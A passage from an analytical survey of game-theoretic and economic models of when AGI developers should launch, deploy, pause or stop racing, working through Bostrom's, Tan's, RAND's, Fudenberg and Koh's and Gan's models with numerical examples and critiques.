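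The most important assumption is that breakthroughs outweigh backlashes. Suppose three in five jumps are breakthroughs with an average size of 30, in the model's units, and the rest are backlashes with an average size of 50. Breakthroughs then add an average of 18 per jump and backlashes subtract 20, so the expected time to launch is infinite. If breakthroughs averaged 40, they would add 24 and the expected time would be finite. More frequent jumps can bring the launch forward or delay it, depending on this balance. Gries and Naudé also find that good prospects after launch can lead a company to release an early, imperfect and perhaps unsafe version.

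In the model, the profit that triggers a launch is proportional to everything the company has spent on research so far, with interest. At an interest rate of 5 percent, a company that spends 1 unit a year has accumulated costs of about 13 after ten years and 34 after twenty, so it would require about 2.6 times as much profit to launch in year twenty as in year ten. I think this is a mistake. The company cannot get that money back whether it launches or not, so past spending should not affect the decision. The cost of continuing should matter instead, and it is a reason to launch sooner.

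Gries and Naudé conclude that developing AGI will take too long and cost too much for most private entrepreneurs, and that governments or very large companies such as Google will build it if anyone does. This may well be right, but they do not estimate the cost, how long the research would take or the size of the jumps, so the conclusion comes more from their general account of radical innovation than from the model. They also expect a dangerous race to be easier to avoid with few developers, although the company in their model has no rival. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) adds a rival and a catastrophe that would hit both.

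### How long to run a dangerous technology

Jones (2024), in *The AI Dilemma*, looks at the decision from society's point of view. A planner can use AI that makes everyone richer but carries a constant yearly risk of human extinction, and has to choose how many years to run it before switching it off.

Suppose AI raises consumption by 10 percent a year, the yearly risk of extinction is 1 percent, and people value a year of life at six times what they consume in a year. Another year of AI then adds 10 percent of a year's consumption, while the expected loss from extinction is 1 percent of six years' consumption, or 6 percent of one year's, so the planner should continue. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them, and the value of a year of life rises relative to consumption. Once a year of life is worth ten years' consumption, the expected loss equals the gain and the planner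 should stop.

The planner stops running AI sooner if extra consumption loses its value faster. If an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone who is twice as rich, the planner runs AI for 40 years, consumption rises about 55-fold, and the total risk of extinction is 33 percent. If it is worth a quarter as much, the planner stops after four and a half years, with a total risk of about 4 percent. Economists disagree about which assumption better describes people, and their evidence comes from much smaller changes in income.

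In Jones's model, the planner should accept much more risk if AI also lowers ordinary death rates. The planner is then weighing lives against lives, and extra years of life lose their value more slowly than extra consumption does.

This is a decision about when to stop. The planner has no reason to delay starting, because the yearly risk never falls. Houlden (2024), in *An Extension for EAs and a Summary for Non-economists*, added pauses that make AI safer. An August 2025 correction reported that the original code had missed the best solutions in some cases, and that the new code found some cases in which a pause was worthwhile.

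### The best date for superintelligence

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) gives the decision-maker a reason to wait, since the risk that launching kills everyone falls as safety research advances. He counts only the interests of people alive today, who have about 40 years left on average. He assumes that superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, would raise this to about 1,400 years if all went well. If the choice were to launch now or never, launching would increase their life expectancy as long as the risk of killing everyone was below 97 percent. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33 percent.

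When the launch can wait, the reduction in risk from waiting has to be weighed against the deaths that occur in the meantime. With 40 years of life left on average, about 2.5 percent of people die each year and would miss the benefits. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 20 percent and safety work cuts it by a tenth each year. Waiting a year then lowers the risk by 2 percentage points, but 2.5 percent of people lose an 80 percent chance of a very long life, which is also a loss of 2 points. The launch should therefore happen when the risk is about 20 percent. The exact figures in the second column below follow from Bostrom's assumptions, and the waits are from his own calculations.

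| Yearly fall in the risk | Risk at which to launch | Wait if the risk starts at 20% | Wait if the risk starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

These results depend heavily on whom we count. Suppose the launch risk starts at 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year. If humanity's survival were all that mattered, and humanity faced a 0.1 percent chance of extinction each year without superintelligence, the best wait would rise from eight months to about 29 years, and the risk at launch would be just under 1 percent. Bostrom made the case for very long delays in a 2003 paper, but leaves that perspective for later work in the new one. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström reads the new paper as an argument for accelerating AI and finds that position abhorrent.

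Bostrom then supposes that safety research goes fastest once AGI exists and researchers can study it. In one scenario, the risk falls at a rate of 70 percent a year for about four months, 25 percent for the next year, 5 percent for the five years after that, and then 2 percent. The best pause before launch is about four months if the initial risk is 5 percent, 1.3 years if it is 20 or 50 percent, and 6.3 years if it is 80 percent or more. These are exactly the points at which Bostrom assumes that safety progress slows, so the results mostly reflect that assumption. The general advice, to develop AGI quickly and pause before launching it, depends on fast early safety progress. Even then, a pause could push development towards less careful countries. Computing power and algorithms might also keep improving during the pause, so that AI would advance dangerously fast once the pause ended.

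A decision-maker who can respond to safety test results does better than one who fixes the launch date in advance. In Bostrom's model, the initial risk is equally likely to be any of seven values between 1 and 99 percent, which average 50 percent, and the chance of failing a test equals the risk. If the system doesn't become safer between tests, passing one test lowers the expected risk to about 20 percent, and passing a second lowers it to about 12 percent.

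### Inputs that nobody can estimate

A developer knows what its chips and loans cost and what its models earn. It can measure how quickly the cost of a given capability has fallen and how many months its rivals took to catch up, although the results depend on the test used to compare models. With these figures it can at least calculate next year's hurdle for a training run.

A frontier AI developer cannot estimate the growth rate of the prize well enough to calculate a trigger. Even ten years of data give only a rough estimate of growth for an ordinary project, and a frontier AI developer has a shorter record and probably a more volatile business. Volatility is also harder to measure than usual, because no traded asset moves exactly with the value of AGI. There is too little history to estimate the jumps in Gries and Naudé's model, since Gries and Naudé name only about four since 1973. A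 developer can measure how much of its research AI now does, but it cannot tell from this how much sooner the next model will arrive.

The risk of catastrophe and the speed at which safety work reduces it are the hardest inputs to estimate, and they have the largest effect on the answer. In Bostrom's model, changing only the yearly rate of safety progress moves the optimal level of risk at launch from 69 percent to 1 percent. No one has launched a superintelligence before, so there is no past frequency to use as an estimate. Tests like Bostrom's can tell a very dangerous system from a fairly safe one but are poor at finer distinctions. If a system's risk seemed equally likely at first to be 10 or 20 percent, the system would have to pass about 20 tests in a row before the lower figure was ten times as likely as the higher one.

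## Adding a catastrophe that all rivals would share

*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, combines the risk of catastrophe in Bostrom's model, which has no competitors, with the competition in Weeds's, where firms can lose only what they spend on research. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) credits it as the first formal model of a race to the bottom in AI safety. In the 2016 model, teams choose how many precautions to take, and the risk of disaster depends on how capable the teams are, how hostile they are to each other and what they know. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), Abraham, Kavner and Moon object that the model leaves out why the teams invest at all.

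Tan's *The Suicide Region*, first posted in December 2025 and revised in May 2026, models when a rival would deploy. The two rivals in the model are the United States and China, but the algebra would be the same for two companies.

### Two thresholds

Each rival is able to deploy AGI, and the first to do so ends the game. Deployment costs K. With probability q the system is safe and worth V, of which the leader keeps 1 − S and the follower gets the rest, S. If the system is unsafe, a catastrophe costs each of them D, whoever deployed it. The two positions are therefore worth

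leading: (1 − S)qV − (1 − q)D − K

following: SqV − (1 − q)D

Tan expects S to be close to zero because he thinks whoever gets AGI first will dominate the other side economically and militarily. The chance of safety, q, rises with the time spent on safety research, quickly at first and then more slowly.

A rival that is certain the other will otherwise deploy wants to go first when leading is worth more than following. Setting the two expressions equal gives

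V = K/((1 − 2S)q)

Tan calls this the preemption threshold. His survival threshold is the value above which leading is worth more than nothing:

V = (K + (1 − q)D)/((1 − S)q)

Suppose K is 1, S is 0.1 and q is 0.8, so the chance of catastrophe is one in five. The last row of the table is for a planner who adds the two rivals' payoffs.

| | D = 10 | D = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Leading beats following above | 1.56 | 1.56 |
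| Leading is worth more than nothing above | 4.17 | 6.94 |
| The planner would deploy above | 6.25 | 11.25 |

Doubling the loss from catastrophe, D, from 10 to 20 raises the survival threshold by two thirds and leaves the preemption threshold unchanged. Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the suicide region, where a rival deploys even though it expects to lose by doing so. The doubling widens this region from 2.60 to 5.38. Tan's proof that the region grows with D subtracts the upper threshold from the lower and then drops a minus sign, but the conclusion is correct. Tan also misstates the condition for the region to exist. The two threshold formulas imply that it exists whenever D is more than KS/((1 − 2S)(1 − q)), which is only 0.625 here.

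D drops out of the preemption threshold because the leader and the follower lose the same amount in a catastrophe, and neither can avoid that loss by staying out. If V is 3 and D is 10, leading is worth −0.84 and following is worth −1.76. If D is 20, leading is worth −2.84 and following −3.76. Leading is better by 0.92 in both cases. With S at zero, the preemption threshold is K/q, as in the winner-takes-all race, which is also the break-even point for a developer that ignores the catastrophe.

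### Rivals who each think they are safer

The catastrophe matters again if a rival believes that its own system would be safer than the other's. By going first, it then reduces the risk to itself as well as winning the prize. With S at zero, Tan's preemption threshold becomes

(K − D × (own q − rival's q))/own q

If both sides have a q of 0.8, the threshold is 1.25. If a rival estimates its own q at 0.8 and the other side's at 0.75, its threshold falls to 0.63 when D is 10. When D is 20, it would deploy even if AGI were worth nothing, to stop the other side from deploying. A developer that thinks it is the safer one therefore has more reason to hurry the more it fears a catastrophe. Both sides may believe they are safer, though at most one can be right. Tan finds this reasoning in public statements by the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI.

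He also uses the formulas to argue that a "warning shot", a limited disaster that frightens everybody, would not slow the race. It would raise estimates of D, which doesn't affect the preemption threshold, and would speed up anyone who thinks the other side is careless. But a warning shot seems at least as likely to change estimates of q as of D. If it cut estimates of q from 0.8 to 0.5, the preemption threshold in the first example would rise from 1.56 to 2.5, because an unsafe system is less likely to win the prize. That is still far below the new survival threshold of 13.3.

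### Liability and prize sharing

The planner's threshold is higher than the other two because the planner counts the catastrophe twice and the prize once. Tan proposes two ways to move the rivals towards the planner's threshold. He doubts that voluntary pauses would help, since they don't change the payoffs.

One remedy is to make the leader liable for an extra loss that the follower doesn't share. To make the liability credible, the leader would pay a deposit into an escrow account or through a catastrophe bond before deploying. In the example, a liability of 5 doubles the preemption threshold to 3.13. If S is zero, the liability must be twice D to match the planner's threshold, which Tan calls the double liability rule. If S is 0.1 and D is 10, a liability of 15 is enough.

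Tan concedes that nobody could post twice the cost of a global catastrophe, so he considers the rule more useful for disasters that people would survive. His formula also doesn't quite fit his scheme. It assumes that the leader loses the deposit only if the system turns out to be unsafe, which happens one time in five. Under his scheme, the leader forfeits the deposit for deploying without an independent safety certificate, even if the system proves safe. Because that loss is certain, a deposit of 3 would be enough to deter the leader, instead of 15. Much would then depend on whether the certifier can tell a safe system from an unsafe one.

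The other remedy is to raise S, the follower's share. Tan suggests a windfall clause, a commitment to share out the very large profits that AGI might bring. The share needed to match the planner's threshold is

S = (1 − q)D/(K + 2(1 − q)D)

which is 0.4 when D is 10 and 0.44 when D is 20. At a share of 0.4, both of Tan's thresholds and the planner's are 6.25, and the suicide region disappears. If the follower gets half, leading is never worth more than following, because only the leader pays K. Each side would then prefer the other to deploy, as in the waiting contests that cheap imitation causes. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find both distortions in their own model of deployment. A first-mover advantage can make firms deploy too early, especially when their technologies are alike, but firms may also hold back to learn from a rival's experiment at no cost.

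Tan would accept a share that is too high because he thinks the losses from delay are finite and recoverable. Bostrom's calculation is a reason to doubt this, since deaths during the delay are permanent losses. A more serious problem is that the winner could refuse to share. Tan sets S near zero because the winner would dominate everyone else, but he does not explain who could make such a powerful winner share.

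### If neither side deploys

At a V of 3, a rival in Tan's model gets −0.84 from leading and −1.76 from following, but it can follow only if the other has deployed. If neither deploys, there is no catastrophe and neither pays K, so both get 0, which is better than −0.84. The conclusion that they will race therefore holds only if each expects the other to deploy.

How strong that belief has to be is easy to calculate. Suppose a developer can be sure of going first by deploying now. It does better to deploy only if the chance that the other side is about to do so is higher than these figures:

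| Value of AGI (V) | D = 10 | D = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 85% | 93% |
| 3 | 48% | 76% |
| 4 | 7% | 58% |

The loss from catastrophe, D, no longer cancels. Tan shows that a larger D widens the range of values where a race is possible. But it also means each side will deploy only if it is more confident that the other will too, and the required confidence approaches certainty as D grows. Joint delay between research firms depends on trust in the same way.

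Tan's comparison with nuclear weapons shows that his result depends on what he assumes about waiting. He argues that the harm from nuclear war deters a first strike because the threshold for striking, (K + (1 − q)D)/q, rises with D. With S at zero, the survival threshold for AGI has the same formula. But he assumes that a country that does not launch its missiles is left in peace and gets about zero, whereas a country that does not deploy AGI suffers the consequences of its rival's deployment. If he had assumed that the rival would hold back in both cases, D would deter both a first strike and AGI deployment.

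He comes close to accepting this when he discusses monitoring. He expects that a developer would ignore the preemption threshold and wait for the survival threshold if reliable inspections showed that the other side could not deploy for a long time. He also warns that inspections could do harm late in the race, because a country that learned its rival was nearly ready might rush to deploy an unsafe system.

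Tan's result assumes that somebody will deploy, which is more plausible when there are more rivals. Suppose each rival has an independent 20 percent chance of deploying soon. With one rival, a developer in the example should wait when V is 3. With three, the chance that at least one deploys is 49 percent, just enough to make going first the better choice if the payoffs are otherwise the same. Tan says his result carries over to several rivals because D cancels between every pair of them.

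### What waiting would be worth

Tan acknowledges that his thresholds contain neither the volatility of V nor its growth rate, and he leaves the best date for deployment to later research. He begins by asking why countries are hurrying when real-options theory implies that they should wait under extreme uncertainty. But his thresholds compare payoffs only at the moment of deployment. Because they leave out the option value of waiting, they cannot show that rivalry outweighs it.

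The formula for a firm with no rival gives an idea of how much is missing. If q stays at 0.8 and D is 10, a lone developer that deploys pays K and takes on an expected loss of 2, for a full cost of 3 and a return of 0.8V. At an interest rate of 4 percent, with no growth and a volatility of 0.2, it should wait until the return is twice the cost, which happens when V reaches 7.5. At a volatility of 0.5, it should wait until V reaches about 18.5. Both values are well above the survival threshold.

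Waiting has a further value in Tan's set-up because q improves over time. If q reaches 0.8 after eight years of safety research, his curve puts it at 0.9 about three and a half years later. The survival threshold would then fall from 4.17 to 2.47, and the value of leading at a V of 3 would rise from −0.84 to 0.43. Two rivals who both wait can therefore expect more than the 0 in the simple comparison. This makes restraint easier to sustain, provided each side can trust the other through those years.

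### When restraint is stable

Abraham and colleagues at the research organisation RAND compare restraint with acceleration. In their model, two countries each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one, in effect pacing and racing. Exactly one country will develop AGI, receiving a payoff of A while the other receives B. If both choose the same pace, each has a half chance of being first. If only one races, the country that paces has a smaller chance, x. If either races, both incur the same loss, c.

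Suppose A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.2. These are one country's expected payoffs:

| This country | The other country | c = 1 | c = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paces | Paces | 6 | 6 |
| Races | Paces | 7.4 | 4.4 |
| Paces | Races | 2.6 | −0.4 |
| Races | Races | 5 | 2 |

When c is 1, each country does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and get 5, when both would have got 6 by pacing. This is a prisoner's dilemma. When c is 4, a country still does better by racing if the other races, but it does better by pacing if the other paces. Both racing and both pacing are then equilibria, and the countries' problem is to reach the better one, which is pacing. Restraint is stable if c is above (0.5 − x)(A − B), the expected gain from being the only one to race, which is 2.4 here.

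The loss from a catastrophe cancels in the two rows where the other country races, since this country suffers it either way, but not in the rows where the other country paces. Tan's argument covers only the case where the other country races. In the RAND model, a country should race if it thinks the chance of its rival racing is above 1 − 2.4/c, which is 40 percent when c is 4 and 70 percent when c is 8. Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman had already argued in 2024 that the AI race is a problem of trust rather than a prisoner's dilemma.

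Restraint looks more attractive in this model partly because a country gives up so little by pacing. It still has a 50% chance of winning the whole prize, and AGI developed at the baseline pace causes none of the shared harm. In Tan's model, by contrast, rivals get nothing while they wait. Real developers are probably somewhere in between, since slowing down would delay their revenue and reduce the risk without removing it.

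Abraham and colleagues then let the countries choose again each round until one develops AGI. Suppose AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving in any round, the countries' earnings in the meantime are the same at either pace, and once either country races, both race from then on. A country that breaks away then gains only if AGI arrives before the other responds, so its expected gain falls from 2.4 to 0.24, and restraint can hold even when c is 1. If AGI were 50 percent likely to arrive each round, the gain would be 1.2 and restraint would fail. On this reasoning, restraint becomes harder to sustain as AGI gets closer. Restraint also requires each country to see what the other is doing, and Abraham and colleagues regard verification as essential.

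In both models, racing remains an equilibrium however terrible the catastrophe, because a country that expects its rival to race cannot escape the catastrophe by holding back. This changes if holding back protects a player from the catastrophe. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a game in which a developer that always plays safe gets 5.4 against a reckless rival, whatever the risk of disaster. Two reckless developers get 68 each if they avoid disaster. Once the risk is above about 92 percent, each would do better to play safe and get the 5.4, so racing stops being an equilibrium. Between about 52 and 92 percent, the players may settle on either safety or recklessness. According to Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), a shared catastrophe can also rule out racing if developers keep adjusting their speed as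 they watch each other.

### Choosing between speed and safety

Tan treats safety as something that comes with time. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) instead models it as a choice. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which reduces the risk of catastrophe but slows the firm down. If the same total resources are spread over more firms, each puts a larger share into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

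They also find a critical market size. In markets below that size, firms expect to gain from achieving AGI, but in larger ones they race even though achieving it has a negative expected value. Wioletta Dziuda explained why to UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's policy school. A catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well compete and hope to win. Tan's reasoning is the same, but it is more convincing in a crowded market, where many other firms would keep racing if one withdrew.

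Their conclusion about restraint is more hopeful than Tan's. If one firm can convincingly commit to spending more on safety and moving more slowly, its competitors slow down too, and all of them may be better off. Bueno de Mesquita suggests that this gives firms a selfish reason to ask for regulation, because a rule that binds everyone reduces the pressure to skimp on safety.

Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it also makes AGI more dangerous depends on whether the market is above or below the critical size. Below that size, firms may put some of the extra resources into safety, which lowers the risk. Limits on computing power could therefore raise the risk in a small market. Dziuda favours limiting the number of firms and supporting those that remain.

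## Working out when rival AI developers would stop or slow down

Weeds's firms decide when to start research, and Tan's rivals decide when to deploy. Frontier AI developers started years ago and are already racing, so they must decide how far to go before stopping. Stopping means giving up growth and perhaps losing customers to a rival that carries on, but carrying on adds to the chance of a catastrophe that would end everyone's profits. The size of that catastrophe did not affect Tan's comparison, but it matters here if a developer that stops can expect its rival to notice and stop too.

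### A race that each firm can leave only once

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that advance their technology at the same steady speed until they stop. A firm that stops cannot start again, but it keeps earning from the technology it has. Its profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. While at least one firm is still advancing, a disaster may end both firms' profits for good. The disaster rate, λ, depends only on how advanced the leading firm is. The danger ends once both firms have stopped, because in the model it comes from developing new technology, not from using it.

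Once its rival has stopped, a firm that continues a little longer raises all its future profits by a small percentage but adds a small chance of losing them all. It should therefore continue while doing so raises profits at a faster rate than the disaster rate, and stop when the two rates are equal. The interest rate doesn't change when the firm should stop, because it affects the gain and the loss equally.

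In one of their examples, each firm earns a share of a prize. The prize grows at a rate of 0.3 a year as the firm's own technology advances, and the share depends on the firm's lead. Two level firms get half each, and a firm one year ahead gets 73 percent. A firm that starts to pull ahead of a level rival increases its share at a rate of 0.5 a year, so its profits grow at 0.8 in all. The disaster rate starts at 0.2 a year and itself grows at a rate of 0.4. It reaches 0.8 after

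ln(0.8/0.2)/0.4 = 3.47 years

The firms do not develop the technology past this point in any equilibrium. If one firm has already stopped when year 3.47 arrives, the other would gain at most 0.8 a year by going on and would face a disaster rate of 0.8 and rising, so it stops too. When both are still going, each knows that if it stops, the other will see this and stop too. Stopping therefore ends the danger at once and leaves the firms level. Neither firm can do better by going on, because even if its rival stopped immediately and let it pull ahead, the extra profit would not make up for the extra danger.

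In every equilibrium, the technology also advances at least as far as a firm would take it if its rival had never got beyond the starting point. Such a firm would stop after 1.91 years. If both firms planned to stop together before then, either could gain by continuing alone for a while.

Both dates are later than the firms would choose if they could commit to a common date. When they advance together, neither gains share from the other, so their profits grow at only 0.3 a year, and they should stop once the disaster rate reaches 0.3.

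| Stopping point | Years | Chance of disaster by then |
|---|---|---|
| Best common date for both firms | 1.01 | 22% |
| Floor | 1.91 | 44% |
| Ceiling | 3.47 | 78% |

So firms that can observe each other perfectly will not race forever, but they may still race long enough to make a disaster likely. Fudenberg and Koh also compute the equilibrium in which the firms have settled in advance which of them stops first. With these numbers, both firms then race until they reach the ceiling. They stop before the ceiling, at different dates, only if a lead is worth more than assumed here, with a firm one year ahead getting more than about 86 percent of the prize.

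The argument for the ceiling also holds for more than two firms. Each firm that stops knows the others will see it stop, and firms keep stopping until only one is left, which prefers to stop anyway.

The ceiling is less robust to mistakes about the danger. If both firms believed that the disaster rate started at 0.1 when it really started at 0.2, they would put the ceiling at 5.2 years, and the true chance of disaster by then would be 97 percent. The ceiling also exists only if the disaster rate rises. If the rate stayed at 0.2, the firms in the example would never have a reason to stop.

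A bigger difficulty is that stopping may not end the danger. Suppose that the technology remains as dangerous after both firms stop as it was on the day they did. A firm then bears the current disaster rate whatever it does, and only the increase from going further counts against going on. Fudenberg and Koh show that level firms would stop only once their profit growth had fallen to

(yearly increase in λ)/(interest rate + λ)

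In the example, this is at most 0.4, which is below the profit growth of 0.8, so the firms would never stop. A higher disaster rate gives them even less reason to stop in this case, because a firm that already expects to lose everything has less to protect.

### When it takes time to notice a stop

A developer could halt its largest training run without its rivals knowing for months. In the next version of the model, a firm learns that its rival has stopped only after a random delay. Until then, the firm that stopped loses ground to a rival that is still improving, and the danger continues.

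This case uses simpler profits. A firm's own progress raises its profit at a rate a, and its rival's progress lowers it at a rate b. Suppose a is 0.5, b is 0.25, the interest rate is 10 percent and the disaster rate stays at 1 a year, so a disaster would strike after about a year on average. Stopping together at once is worth 10 times a firm's current yearly profit, while racing forever is worth 1.2 times. With perfect observation, both firms would stop immediately.

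With a delay, racing forever may also be an equilibrium, since a firm that stops alone may get no response before the disaster. This happens when the average delay is longer than

(λ − a + b)/(interest rate × a)

which is 15 years in the example. That is a very undemanding standard, and it reflects how much better stopping is than racing with these numbers. If the disaster rate were 0.6, the limit would be seven years. Even when the delay is longer than the limit, there are other equilibria in which both firms stop.

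When news travels faster than this, the race ends in every equilibrium of the example, but each firm would rather stop second, so both wait briefly for the other to stop. If the average delay is one month, stopping second is worth about half a year's profit more than stopping first. But each month that both hold out costs each firm about 0.6 of a year's profit, because the disaster may strike, so neither holds out for long. Fudenberg and Koh prove that, under fairly general conditions, the average overshoot beyond the ceiling shrinks in proportion to the delay.

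### When the rival might never stop

So far, each firm has been certain that its rival would stop if stopping were sensible. Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that some firms never stop, and that nobody can tell in advance which ones. In the same example, the disaster rate is still 1, but each firm now gives its rival about an 8 percent chance of being willing to stop.

Two firms willing to stop can end the race in two ways. They can both stop on an agreed date, without waiting for proof that the other has stopped, or one can stop first and count on the other to follow when it notices. Either way, a firm risks stopping when its rival never will. The expected loss from this risk is 0.40 years of profit relative to continuing the race. The table compares this loss with the expected gains, also in years of profit.

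| Average time to notice a stop | Gain from stopping on the agreed date instead of waiting for proof | Gain from stopping first | Expected cost if the rival never stops | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 years | 0.46 | 0.10 | 0.40 | Willing firms stop together, or both race forever |
| 1 year | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.40 | Both race forever |
| 4 months | 0.11 | 0.49 | 0.40 | One firm may stop first and the other follow |

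When news is slow, a firm that keeps racing until it has proof that its rival has stopped is likely to meet the disaster before the proof arrives, so it does better to stop on the agreed date. Faster news makes waiting for proof less risky, so both firms wait and neither stops. Only when news is faster still does a firm do better to stop first, because a willing rival will follow before much can go wrong. At this level of trust, the agreed stop breaks down once better monitoring cuts the average time to notice below about 2.3 years, and nothing replaces it until that time falls below about seven months. Between those two times, disaster is certain in every equilibrium.

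Even with news in four months, two firms that are both willing to stop could still race forever. Fudenberg and Koh can show only that the probability of this is at most about 66 percent. If each firm gave the other less than about a 5 percent chance of being willing to stop, no monitoring would be fast enough. That threshold is low because, in the example, stopping together is worth much more than racing. A firm with less to gain would need to think its rival more likely to be willing to stop.

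Tan feared that inspections late in a race could cause a rush to deploy. Here inspections do harm in a different way, by giving each side a reason to wait for the other to stop first. An agreement to stop on a fixed date may therefore need either monitoring fast enough to reward whichever side stops first, or enough trust that neither side wants to check.

The results on delay and trust apply only to two firms. Trust would probably be harder with more rivals, because the danger remains if even one firm is unwilling to stop or slow down.

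### Firms that can slow down and speed up again

Real developers can pause and then resume. The proof of the ceiling fails when firms can do this, because stopping no longer commits a firm to anything. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh let each of two firms choose any speed from a full stop to full speed and change it at any time.

The model also includes a safety threshold, which represents what safety research and public institutions can cope with. The threshold rises at a constant fraction, g, of the firms' full speed. The disaster rate is zero while the leading firm is at or below the threshold and positive while the firm is above it. During a pause, the rate stays positive until the threshold catches up. Pacing means advancing exactly as fast as the threshold rises.

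Suppose that developing at full speed raises a firm's own profit at a rate of 50 percent a year and lowers its rival's at a rate of 40 percent, and that safety advances at half of full speed. If both firms race, their profits grow by 10 percent a year. If both pace themselves to match safety, their profits grow by 5 percent. Racing therefore adds 5 points of growth but exposes them to the disaster rate. If the disaster rate above the threshold is below 5 percent a year, both firms prefer to race and permanent pacing is impossible.

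Against a rival that races whatever happens, a leader that slows to half speed loses half of its own 50 percent growth, or 25 points. If the disaster rate is below 25 percent, it does better to race as well. So between 5 and 25 percent, racing and pacing are both equilibria, although both firms would prefer to pace. With own and rival effects a and b, the two boundaries are

(1 − g)(a − b) and (1 − g)a

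When the disaster rate is not constant, Fudenberg and Koh use the constant rate that would make racing from the threshold worth the same.

When the disaster rate is above 25 percent, always racing is no longer an equilibrium, because only the leading firm's technology affects the danger. A leader can keep everyone safe on its own by staying on the threshold until its rival catches up, and at these rates this is worth losing its lead. The RAND model by Abraham and colleagues had no such leader, so racing always remained an equilibrium there.

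These results use their formulas with an interest rate of 20 percent and a constant disaster rate above the threshold. Pacing is worth 6.7 years of current profit in every row.

| Disaster rate above the threshold | Value of racing, in years of profit | Equilibria | Longest the firms would pause for safety to catch up | Longest hidden lag that allows pacing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 7.7 | Racing | None | None |
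| 6% | 6.3 | Racing or pacing | 7 months | 4 months |
| 10% | 5.0 | Racing or pacing | 2.3 years | 20 months |
| 20% | 3.3 | Racing or pacing | 4.0 years | 6.9 years |
| 30% | 2.5 | Pacing | 4.5 years | No limit |

The fourth column covers firms that are already level and above the threshold. If they stop, they remain in danger and earn no growth until safety catches up. If that would take too long, they keep racing, even in the last row. Once a race has got far enough ahead of safety, the firms may therefore no longer choose to end it.

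Faster safety progress, a higher disaster rate and more patient firms all favour pacing. If safety advanced at 90 percent of full speed, the two boundaries would fall from 5 and 25 percent to 1 and 5 percent. But if the disaster rate is zero at the threshold and rises gradually above it, racing can remain an equilibrium however close safety progress comes to full speed, because racing firms then get ahead of safety only slowly.

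In the middle region, firms can sustain pacing by threatening to race. Both pace as long as neither has raced, and if either does, both race forever. Weeds's joint delay is similar but needs no such threat. Fudenberg and Koh prove that, if the disaster rate stays below the upper boundary, permanent pacing is possible exactly when each firm values it at least as much as racing.

This depends on both firms knowing where the threshold is. If one developer honestly thought that current safety methods could handle a slightly more capable model than its rival thought they could, it would slow down only at that higher level, and to its rival this would look like the start of a race. The paper does not cover such disagreements, and it considers only two firms.

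### Work that rivals cannot see

Developers use AI models internally before they release them. A final version of the theoretical model includes a fixed lag between developing a capability and deploying it. Until deployment, the capability is hidden from the firm's rival, earns no profits and causes no danger.

A firm can use the lag to cheat. If it secretly works at full speed for a year while its rival paces at half speed, it gains a half-year lead. The rival will race once it finds out but will never close the gap. The longer the lag, the larger this permanent lead and the more tempting the cheating. The last column of the table gives the longest lag at which pacing can survive, which is only four months at a disaster rate of 6 percent. Above the upper boundary, pacing survives any lag because the danger alone is enough to deter racing. Racing together remains a possible outcome at every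 lag.

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside each company could report on AI systems before release and so shorten the lag. In their model, unlike in *Racing to Ruin*, shorter lags always help, because each firm is sure the other will respond sensibly. They also assume that an unreleased system is harmless. If it could cause a disaster inside the company that built it, secret work would become dangerous earlier and cheating would be less attractive, but a rival would face a risk that it could not see.

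### A racing takeoff and a slower one

These models do not estimate how long AI development would take. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) quantifies the gap between racing and following a common rule. It models three developers during a "takeoff period", from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer chooses a constant share of its computing power to use for research that makes its models more capable, keeps 5 percent for safety research and uses the rest to serve customers.

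Gan's main inputs, a takeoff of 18 months at full speed and a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. He presents them as an illustrative scenario, not as estimates.

In his model, danger comes partly from using a capable model and partly from training a stronger one. Safety knowledge builds up over time and reduces both dangers. A year of safety research at the baseline rate cuts the disaster rate of any later model to 36 percent of what it would have been. A month's delay therefore usually lowers the total danger, and the size of the reduction determines whether a developer is willing to wait.

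Under a common rule that maximised the developers' combined value, another month's delay would be worthwhile if it cut the cumulative disaster rate by at least 0.25 percentage points, which is the monthly interest rate. A developer choosing alone would require a cut of about 8.3 points, 33 times as large. It bears only a third of the danger from its own research, which triples the required cut to 0.75 points. Arriving early also improves its chance of winning a prize for commercial leadership, which adds another 7.5 points.

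| Case | Computing power for capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Each bears all the danger of its own research, but still competes for the prize | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Speed no longer helps to win the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

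Removing only the prize for speed closes 91 percent of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule. If developers already bear all the danger of their own research, removing the prize closes only the remaining 39 percent. The prize and the danger that developers don't bear multiply each other's effects, so there is no single correct way to divide the gap between them. Gan averages the two figures to get 65 percent for the prize. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75, that average falls to 44 percent.

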